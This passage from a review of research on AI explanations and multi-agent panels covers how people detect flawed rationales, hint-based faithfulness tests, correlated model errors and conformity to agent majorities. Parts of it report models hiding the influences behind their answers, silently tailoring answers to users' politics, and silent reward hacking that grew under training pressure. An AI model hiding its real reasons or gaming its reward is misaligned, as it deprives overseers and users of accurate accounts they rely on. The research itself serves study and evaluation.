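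Contradictions inside an explanation also make readers more wary. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of just under half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the model's output rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

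### Flaws that readers miss

Planting errors in the rationales allows a cleaner comparison. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people six answers to factual questions, three with a sound rationale and three with a flawed one. When the question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the answer was always no, but the flawed rationale first placed Miami in California and then on the Atlantic. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence and others with one expressing doubt.

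Participants accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. Tone mattered at least as much. They accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 84% after a doubtful one and 91% when there was neither. Timing had no significant effect on acceptance, which was 89% when the rationale appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a delay and 88% when participants had to click to see it.

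These results fit both accounts, since readers noticed some errors but also responded to a sentence that carried no evidence. Noticing an error did not always lead to a better decision, as anyone who rejected the Miami answer because of its rationale rejected a correct answer. Sun and colleagues write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did, but the experiment cannot support that comparison because every participant saw rationales.

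How often people notice a flaw in a rationale depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral scenarios, showed 800 people one scenario each, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped a premise or a step. When there was no error, about 16% still reported one. People reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the wording was confident and 50.4% when it was hedged.

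Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read flawless reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while readers who noticed one gave it 1.99. Omissions, the errors readers are least likely to notice, were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. Readers may notice even fewer errors outside the laboratory, because the experiment prompted participants with a direct question about errors. Since moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, the experiment measures how closely people read but not whether they decided well.

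### A hiring criterion the AI could not see

An omission should be easiest to notice for a reader who already knows what is missing. Chen, Gao and Liang's *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* tests that case with 752 online participants, who played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education ($E$), experience ($X$) and personality fit ($F$). A formula decided who was a correct hire:

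$$\log \frac{P(\text{hire})}{1 - P(\text{hire})} = \text{constant} + 1.0\,E + 1.2\,X + 1.5\,F.$$

Personality fit had the largest weight, but the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was never given it. Participants did not see it in the first 20 rounds but did in the next 20, after the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information. In every round, participants studied ten past hiring decisions, made their own choice, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and received no feedback between rounds.

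One group saw only the recommendation, after a message saying the AI was thinking. A second group also saw a single line of reasoning. A third group saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without private knowledge | Agreement with private knowledge | Accuracy gained from private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
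| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Once they had private knowledge, all three groups agreed with the AI less and decided more accurately. But the groups that saw reasoning departed from the AI less often and gained less accuracy (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and 0.002 for extensive). Chen, Gao and Liang call this crowding out, because trust in the AI displaces what the person knows. Neither asking people for a first decision nor warning them about the missing information prevented it.

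The effect is small. Over 20 candidates, four percentage points of agreement is less than one decision, and the group with extensive reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the gain. The smaller gain also mixes two things. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be a group's accuracy without and with private knowledge. The gap between the groups with no reasoning and extensive reasoning is then

$$18.2 - 15.0 = (A_2^{\text{none}} - A_2^{\text{ext}}) + (A_1^{\text{ext}} - A_1^{\text{none}}) = 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

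The first bracket is the harm that reasoning did once people had private knowledge. The second is any benefit it brought before then, when people did well to follow the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang report modest gains in accuracy at that earlier stage, so the harm was probably less than 3.2 points.

One of the AI's rationales shows how the crowding out could happen. It recommended against a candidate with education 1 and experience 3 because the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and education 4. Participants could confirm this from the list of past decisions. But suppose the rejected person had a personality fit of 1 and the new candidate has 5. In the formula, the new candidate loses 3 points for education and gains 6 for fit, which makes the odds of a correct hire about 20 times higher than the rejected person's. The rationale would then be misleading even though every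 statement in it is true. Participants could have noticed that the list was missing something, because two past candidates with education 3 and experience 2 had opposite outcomes.

Shortening the reasoning did not remove the effect. Agreement was nearly the same with one line of reasoning as with three, so designers cannot assume that a two-sentence rationale is safe because it is short. The three-line version also provides little evidence about a panel whose agents disagree. The researchers had instructed a model to write three reasons for a decision already made, so this version resembles three agents in full agreement. Their instructions for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". This made the displays easy to compare, but it also removed any sign of doubt that might have led participants to return to their own knowledge.

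### When a rationale helps

Neither account fits all of these results, and the same reader can show both effects. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on whether the reader can check the rationale's claims, whether its flaws show in the text, and whether the reader has relevant knowledge to compare it with. The LSAT students came closest to meeting all three conditions, and they accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. The exam-problem readers mostly lacked the knowledge. The hiring participants had it and could check every claim, but nothing in the rationale reminded them to consider personality fit when they decided.

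Designers can do the most about the second condition. A rationale can state which fact is missing, as in the school-trip example. In the hiring task, it could have ended with a reminder that the AI had no information on personality fit. Chen, Gao and Liang gave their warning once, before the second set of decisions, and did not test repeating it beside each recommendation.

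## Whether a stated rationale gives the agent's real reasons

A rationale gives reasons for an answer, and readers often also take it as an account of how the agent reached that answer. That account can be wrong even when the reasons are good. A rationale is faithful if it states what actually produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, and sound if its statements are true and support the answer. Readers can judge plausibility at once and can often check soundness with some work, but they cannot tell from the text alone whether a rationale is faithful.

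In the aquarium example, suppose the class comes from another state, so $1,020 is the right price. The third agent's rationale, that the standard child rate applies because the request does not mention residency, is sound. But if a ticket reseller built this agent and instructed it to quote the highest price it finds, the rationale is unfaithful, because that instruction produced the answer.

Another agent answers $720 and explains that it used the resident rate because school groups usually come from nearby. The rationale is faithful if that guess did produce the price, but it is unsound because this class does not qualify for the resident rate. It is still useful because it shows the teacher that the agent guessed.

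### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot observe everything that influences a model's answer, so they plant one influence and look for it in the reasoning. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The usual score is

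$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}.$$

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Young ran a similar test in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), most of them newer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a leaked answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

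The higher figures do not show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scoring method also strongly affects the results. A second method applied to the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

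Even a perfect score would show only that a model acknowledges this kind of hint. Its stated reasoning might still leave out influences that nobody planted.

### When the hint is in the user's email

Agents often get information from files, searches and messages as well as from the user's prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information affects how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received clues to the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some clues stated the preference outright, while others, such as emails, left the model to infer it.

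When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model said in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer. All 15 models said this less often when the clue to that preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also said it less often when they had to infer the preference. Some answers may have matched by coincidence, which would make a model that ignored its tool results look less faithful than it was. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue.

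Telling the models to attribute information to its sources did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's messages without disclosing it.

A panel whose agents can all read the user's email could therefore lean towards the user's politics while each agent gives a different, apparently neutral reason. Training can make models disclose less. According to Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that exploit the scoring) that happened silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

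### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests look for failures, so they give little idea of how much a typical explanation reveals. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed a second model, the predictor, one of the first model's answers, for instance on whether a patient has heart disease. The predictor then guessed the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

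$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the normalised gain is 10/30, or one-third. Explanations from all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, improved the predictions, with gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of its answer contains some information that an outsider cannot reconstruct.

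Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The predictors were AI models, so people might gain more or less from the same explanations.

### From the agent's reasoning to the screen

The text that a panel displays under an answer may be several steps away from the reasoning that produced it. If a developer condenses a rationale from a trace, the summary can lose an influence that the trace disclosed. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the traces and visible answers of the same 12 models in 10,506 cases where they had followed a misleading hint:

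| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The trace mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in 33%. The true gap may be smaller, because Young searched for keywords, some as common as "source" and "evaluation", and a long trace is more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance. The models were answering questions and had no instruction to summarise their traces. A summary that had to include every influence on the answer might mention the hint more often.

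A developer might instead ask each agent to justify its answer after giving it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes researchers deliberately producing unfaithful reasoning in almost the same way, by giving a model the correct answer and asking for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer". Asking for the reasoning first does not entirely solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that a model can keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

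An aggregator that rewrites the agents' reasons can leave out an influence that an agent disclosed. It can't recover influences the agents didn't disclose, because it can read only what they wrote and has no access to the computation behind it. If the aggregator writes its own explanation of an agent's answer, it is like the outside models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, whose explanations were less informative than those of the model that gave the answer. The cover letter in Microsoft's Council carries this risk, although users can still open the two original reports.

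An agent's role can also determine which reasons it gives. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) describes a three-agent system for job seekers. A recruiter agent assesses the applicant's fit for a job, a mentor agent emphasises the applicant's strengths when the recruiter seems too critical, and a moderator agent settles their disagreements and justifies the result. If the mentor praises an applicant's project experience, the experience may be real, but the mentor's instructions would have led it to look for something to praise anyway. A fully faithful rationale would mention those instructions. Users can partly infer them from the label "mentor", but not from a neutral name. This problem is more acute when a developer assigns an agent one side of an argument.

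The 20 job seekers who tried the system rated it as more trustworthy and fair than conventional hiring. Their ratings cannot show whether the agents gave their real reasons, because the participants could not know what had produced the advice.

### Teaching agents to cite the rubric

*From Diagnosis to Redesign* (Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues, 2026) studied how far instructions can change the reasons that agents give. Five copies of one model take turns speaking in a debate to score school essays from 1 to 6. Four supply the claim, the grounds, the warrant (the link between evidence and claim) and the rebuttal, and the fifth, the judge, sets the score. The judge's score exactly matched the human experts' score on only 20 of 72 essays.

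Two researchers labelled the argumentative moves in every turn and compared the debates that ended in right scores with those that ended in wrong ones. Agents in the accurate debates tended to tie their points to the scoring rubric, while agents in the inaccurate debates proposed and challenged scores without consistently doing so. The team then rewrote the agents' instructions. For example, the warrant agent had to name a rubric criterion before judging whether the essay met it.

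When the system scored the same essays again under the new instructions, exact matches rose from 27.8% to 40.3% (29 essays). The system corrected 17 wrong scores but changed 8 correct scores to wrong ones. The improvement is statistically significant in the one-tailed test that the team chose (p = 0.036) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

The wording of the debates changed much more than their accuracy. Turns that appealed to the rubric or a similar standard rose from 52 to 225 out of 360, while objections fell from 57 to 12. In the first round, readers could have taken a well-grounded debate as a sign that the score was right. After the redesign, the pattern of argument no longer distinguished right scores from wrong ones, and 43 of the 72 scores were still wrong. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the new instructions may simply have made every debate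 sound grounded in the rubric. The experiment did not test faithfulness directly, but it is a reason to be cautious about rationales that developers instruct agents to write in an approved form.

### Judging a reason on its merits

Perhaps users need not care where a rationale came from. An argument's strength does not depend on the motives of whoever offers it, so a user could judge whether the stated reasons are good without considering how the agent works. Fok and Weld hold a similar view, that an explanation helps by letting readers verify the answer.

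The argument holds where the user can check the claims independently of the agent. The teacher can open the price list, confirm that non-residents pay $18 and recall where the children live. Those facts determine the ticket price even if a reseller's instruction produced the agent's answer. In the maze experiment, participants could also see that a route crossed a wall without knowing how the simulated AI had drawn the route. But checking the stated claims would not reveal what the reseller's agent left out, such as a group discount.

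The argument fails where the user takes the rationale as evidence of how the agent works. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. The model chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader could judge the principle reasonable on its merits but would have been wrong to expect the model to follow it in the second case. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

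People also use rationales to decide how far to trust an agent next time. After the aquarium trip, the teacher might favour the reseller's agent because it seemed to be the only one that had accounted for residency. If the next trip were to a museum where the class qualified for the lower of two rates, the agent would quote the higher one, perhaps with another plausible reason, and the teacher would be less inclined to check it. A user who cannot verify a rationale has this problem from the first use, because accepting the rationale already means trusting the agent.

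## When several agents agree, and when one dissents

An answer looks safer when several agents give it. How much safer it really is depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that an error by one agent makes an error by another no more likely. The majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

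$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 shows that this figure approaches 100% as the panel grows, and it applies to any independent voters who each do better than chance. If the agents always err together, a panel of any size is right 70% of the time.

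These figures average over unanimous and divided panels, but a user sees one particular split. If each agent is right with probability $p$ and the majority leads by $m$ votes, the odds that the majority is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m.$$

For agents that are right 70% of the time, a 3–0 panel is right 92.7% of the time and a 5–0 panel 98.6%. A 2–1 or 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, because each dissenting vote cancels one majority vote, leaving the equivalent of a single agent. A panel's whole advantage comes from cases where it agrees by a wide margin, so shared mistakes do the most damage there.

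### Agents that make the same mistakes

Language models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a user who saw all the answers would almost always see the right one, but could not always identify it by picking the most common answer.

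Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel really contains. If $k$ agents have errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}.$$

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent voters of similar accuracy. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

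Choosing agents from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models have more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

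Copies of one model can be less independent still. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested small models from 2023 and 2024 alone and in groups of three. On common-sense questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 74.8% of the time alone, and the majority of three copies was right 75.6% of the time. Three equally accurate but independent agents would have reached at least 84%. On school mathematics, however, using three copies of a small Llama model raised accuracy from 76.4% to 87.6%, about as much as independent agents would have. A likely explanation for the difference is that arithmetic errors vary between runs, while a misconception recurs every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives an example of recurring errors. In one set of results on a graduate-level science test, a model's repeated answers were highly consistent on 77% of the entries,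 and 48% of those were wrong.

Agents lose more of their independence when they read one another's answers. Wynn and colleagues had groups of three agents exchange answers and reasons for two rounds, then compared the majority answer's accuracy before and after. Discussion lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups. On a general knowledge test, it lowered accuracy in seven of the ten, and one group fell from 40% to 28%. But on mathematics, it raised accuracy in six groups.

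The agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found a similar effect in a larger model, Llama3-70B. Its rate of conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the largest group of agreeing peers shrank from all six to three.

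When a system shows only the agents' answers, readers can't tell whether three matching answers came from agents that worked separately or from agents that talked until they agreed. The answers come close to three independent judgments only if the agents worked separately.

### Two grounds, or one ground stated twice

Rationales can show a user whether agents that agree have separate reasons for their answer. In the school-trip example, both agents that answer $720 use the resident rate without saying why it applies, so the teacher should count them as one vote. Suppose instead that one agent found the children's addresses in the class register and the other found last year's invoice, which used the resident rate. The teacher would then have two separate reasons to accept the price, because an error in the register would not make the invoice wrong.

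Agents can give different rationales that rest on the same grounds. Two agents may cite two websites that copied the same outdated price list, or they may share a misconception from training and defend it in different ways. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that the interface show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, point out when they reuse the same evidence, and include a short record of why an agent changed its position. They have not yet tested these proposals, but one advantage is that a developer can take some of this information from the system's logs, without relying on the agents' own accounts.

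### Why people follow a majority

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people follow others because they think the others are probably right. In normative conformity, they go along to avoid the discomfort of standing apart. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, the right answer was obvious, but when everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it in 37% of trials on average.

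Informational conformity makes sense if the agents are independent and reasonably accurate. When they are not independent, rationales could correct it by revealing a shared assumption. Rationales do not directly reduce the discomfort of disagreeing, and three agents that explain themselves at length might even feel more insistent than three that just state an answer.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) presented the same content through either one agent or several. People felt more pressure and changed their opinions more when several agents presented it.

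### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how agreement affects decisions that have a right answer. In an experiment run in Japanese, 348 online workers each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three tasks. Some predicted whether a person in American census data from around 1994 earned more than $50,000, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered, saw the advice and answered again.

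The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by applying a series of tests to a case. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. For each prediction, GPT-4o turned the three most influential features into a short explanation. Participants saw the advisers one after another and had to tick the features mentioned in each explanation, so they could not skip the explanations.

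The comparison of panel sizes used 260 participants. On the income task, those with three advisers got 73.7% of predictions right on average, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. Panel size made no detectable difference on the reoffending task, and participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task. The 68% median on dating was still below the 70% that participants could have achieved by copying a single adviser every time.

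A larger panel did not significantly change how often participants gave way when they disagreed with the majority. Agreement within the panel did. The table shows RAIR (how often participants accepted a correction) and RSR (how often they kept a right answer) with three advisers:

| Task | RAIR, unanimous | RAIR, one dissenter | RSR, unanimous | RSR, one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
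| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

On the income questions, participants abandoned about four in five of their correct answers when a unanimous panel disagreed with them. When one agent dissented, participants kept most of the correct answers that the majority opposed, but they also rejected more than half of the majority's valid corrections. Because each question had only two options, any participant who disagreed with the majority had the dissenter as an ally. A single ally also weakened conformity in Asch's experiments.

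In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, dissent arose when the trees disagreed and was not randomly assigned, so the cases with dissent may have been harder. On income, participants were less confident in their first answers to these cases (3.47 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.90). Less confident people would normally change their answers more often, so difficulty probably does not explain why participants kept theirs, though it may have affected the size of the difference.

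Holding firm did not produce better decisions overall. When participants initially disagreed with the majority on the income task, their final answers were right 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 51% with a divided one. Accuracy on the other tasks was also slightly higher with unanimous panels. According to the paper's text, no task showed a significant difference, but its table marks the income difference as significant.

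In the five-adviser panels, advice raised accuracy on all three tasks when four advisers agreed and one dissented. A 3–2 split brought no significant gain on any task and lowered confidence on two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. Another possible reason is that a 3–2 majority of independent advisers provides only as much evidence as a single adviser. But participants did gain from 2–1 majorities, which provide no more evidence than that, so the effort of reconciling five explanations may have contributed.

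Most of the conformity seems to have been informational. Participants reported little pressure from the AI, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Felt pressure correlated significantly with switching in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be chance. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. Still, a few comments described normative pressure, including one from a participant who "had to go along" with the majority.

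The experiment shows that rationales do not prevent conformity, but because every adviser gave an explanation, it does not show whether people would have conformed more or less to bare predictions. Participants could also check little in the explanations. They could confirm that a person had a degree and worked long hours, but not that the tree had weighted these facts correctly.

### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

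People who know a subject well can make better use of an agent's reasons. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. For each part of a bonus question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The number of agents and the presence of explanations never varied, so the results compare cases where the agents happened to agree with cases where they disagreed.

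The teams raised their accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given them 77.6%, but they had no sure way of doing that. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. Teams switched 82% of the time when the agents agreed on the right answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents split, even when one agent was right.

Teams were also more likely to keep a wrong answer when one agent agreed with it. In 31 cases, a team's first answer was wrong, one agent repeated it and the other gave the right answer. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), compared with 2% of the cases in which no agent repeated their mistake. These 31 cases account for about half of all the corrections that teams missed.

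The tournaments provide little evidence about what happens when agents agree on a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% when both agents did so, but their table has no case in which a team gave up a right answer because the agents agreed on a wrong one.

One team's discussion shows that a better rationale can lead a team to side with a dissenting agent. One agent had repeated the team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other had given a different answer with 80% confidence. One player trusted the second agent's citation more because it drew on the wording of the question. The team switched to that agent's answer, in effect going against a majority made up of itself and the first agent, and was right.

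According to a researcher who watched the recordings, when teams revised an answer and had no shared AI answer to adopt, they relied on an explanation in 9.8% of cases and on their own knowledge in 75.2%. They were right 83.3% of the time when they relied on explanations and 90.9% when they relied on their own knowledge. Teams probably used both in some cases, since a player who knows the subject can judge whether a cited clue points to the answer.

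The presence of quotation marks was the best single predictor of which explanation a team chose, but a weak sign that the answer was right. An agent could therefore gain votes by quoting the question without understanding it.

### A dissenter who opposes the user

A dissenter can also challenge a user whom the other agents support. Lee and Lee studied this with 127 people in Britain and the United States. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) describes the experiment in full. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50, then had four rounds of group chat with three GPT-4o agents, reporting their opinion again as they went. Each participant discussed one factual statement and one question of values.

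In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agents agreed with the participant and one opposed them. The third group also began with one opponent, but one of the two supporters switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On the factual statements, three agents that opposed people throughout changed their opinions earliest and most. The difference from the group with spreading dissent was medium to large (0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, depending on the round). A single opposing agent changed opinions least. On questions of values, the groups differed much less.

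Lee and Lee conclude that a lone dissenter slows opinion change and encourages deliberation. But participants with one opponent also had two agents on their side, which is enough to explain why their opinions changed less. Three opponents could also supply more arguments than one, so the experiment, unlike Song and colleagues', does not separate the number of agents from the content of their arguments. It measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. The agents argued their positions in every group, so the experiment also did not vary whether participants saw rationales.

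Participants' written comments are better evidence that a dissenter can make people think. Some dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men", regarded the opposing agent as more independent, and changed their minds when its reasoning was easier to verify.

Spreading dissent had a more worrying effect. By the end of the factual discussion, participants who saw the agents change sides were 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those who faced one constant opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that seeing agents change sides one by one can feel like mounting evidence even when no new evidence has appeared. Some participants did become suspicious when an agent changed sides without explanation. A developer who wanted to persuade users could therefore stage these changes and avoid suspicion by having each agent give a plausible reason.

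### What dissent costs

Dissent helps when the majority is wrong and does harm when it is right. The income results allow a rough estimate of where the balance lies. Let $p$ be the share of disagreements in which the majority is right. If dissent alone caused the change in behaviour, participants would be right equally often with and without it when

$$0.90\,p + 0.21\,(1-p) = 0.46\,p + 0.60\,(1-p),$$

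which gives $p \approx 0.47$. On income, a dissenter would therefore improve decisions only if the majority were wrong in more than about half of its disagreements with the user. The same calculation gives about 0.59 for reoffending and 0.60 for dating.

Genuine dissent is also informative, because a divided panel is usually less reliable than a unanimous one. Suppose three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, and a user is right 64% of the time before advice, the average in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. When the user disagrees with all three advisers, they are right 88% of the time, but when the user disagrees with only two, those two are right 57% of the time. It is therefore sensible to follow a unanimous panel more often, and some of the fall in RAIR under dissent is justified caution.

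A developer would destroy this signal by telling one agent to disagree regardless of the evidence. Suppose a unanimous panel would be right in 88% of the cases where it disagrees with the user. If users behaved as the income participants did, they would be right in about 82% of these cases, but in only about 48% if one agent had been told to dissent.

The case for staged dissent is stronger when agents share their mistakes, as the decision trees apparently did. On income, participants adopted a unanimous panel's answer in 84% of disagreements and ended up right in 57%. The panel was therefore right in at most 73% of disagreements (the 57%, plus the 16% in which participants kept their own answer, if they were wrong every time), well short of 88%. The trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent opinions.

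Ideally, a dissenting agent would make people doubt the majority only when the majority was wrong. A rationale could help with this if it named a fact that the user can check, such as where the schoolchildren live. The vote count alone is not enough, because a 2–1 split looks the same whichever side is right. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues did not test such rationales, because its explanations never said why the verdicts differed.

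## When agents argue opposite sides

An agent in a panel usually dissents because it reached a different answer. A developer can also create disagreement by telling one agent to argue for an answer and another to argue against it. This is meant to make reasons easier to judge by showing them next to opposing ones. In the school-trip example, the third agent's rationale exposed the assumption behind the $720 price, so the teacher only had to decide whether the objection was a good one.

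The drawback is that an agent with an assigned side will argue for it whether or not that side is right. A user who can't check either argument may be persuaded by the better-written one.

### Explaining a decision and advocating it

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, ask how much an explanation explains a model's decision and how much it merely argues for it. A user who sees one explanation is like a judge who has heard only one side of a case. They propose adding a dissenting explanation. If models $f$ and $g$ disagree about a case, $g$'s explanation of its prediction is a dissenting explanation for $f$'s. Each explanation supports a prediction its model actually made, rather than a side it was assigned.

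In a test of the idea, 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A simple text classifier predicted the answer for each review and was wrong on eight. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the words that supported it, highlighted in the review. A third group saw all this plus a second classifier's opposite prediction, with its own highlighted words. The fourth saw the first classifier's evidence both for and against its prediction.

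People who saw the dissenting explanation followed wrong predictions less often than people who saw one explanation (p < 0.001) or one classifier's evidence on both sides (p = 0.009). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If over-reliance falls and accuracy stays the same, people must also be following right predictions less often. With 12 right predictions and eight wrong ones, each three-percentage-point fall in following wrong predictions would come with a two-point fall in following right ones.

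Another 45 people did the task without AI and were right 61% of the time. The group shown dissenting explanations gave the same answers as the first classifier about as often as these people did. The second explanation seems to have largely cancelled the effect of the first and left people to their own judgement. This didn't make them less accurate, because the classifier was right on only 60% of the reviews, but it probably would have if the classifier had been better.

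No group saw the second prediction without its highlighted words, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of showing a rival answer from the effect of showing the reasons for it. Mishra and colleagues cite the version published in 2024 as evidence that adding reasons to a signal of disagreement can increase over-reliance, but that version does not compare disagreement with and without reasons. Highlighted words are also very different from the written rationales of current agents.

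### For and against the same claim

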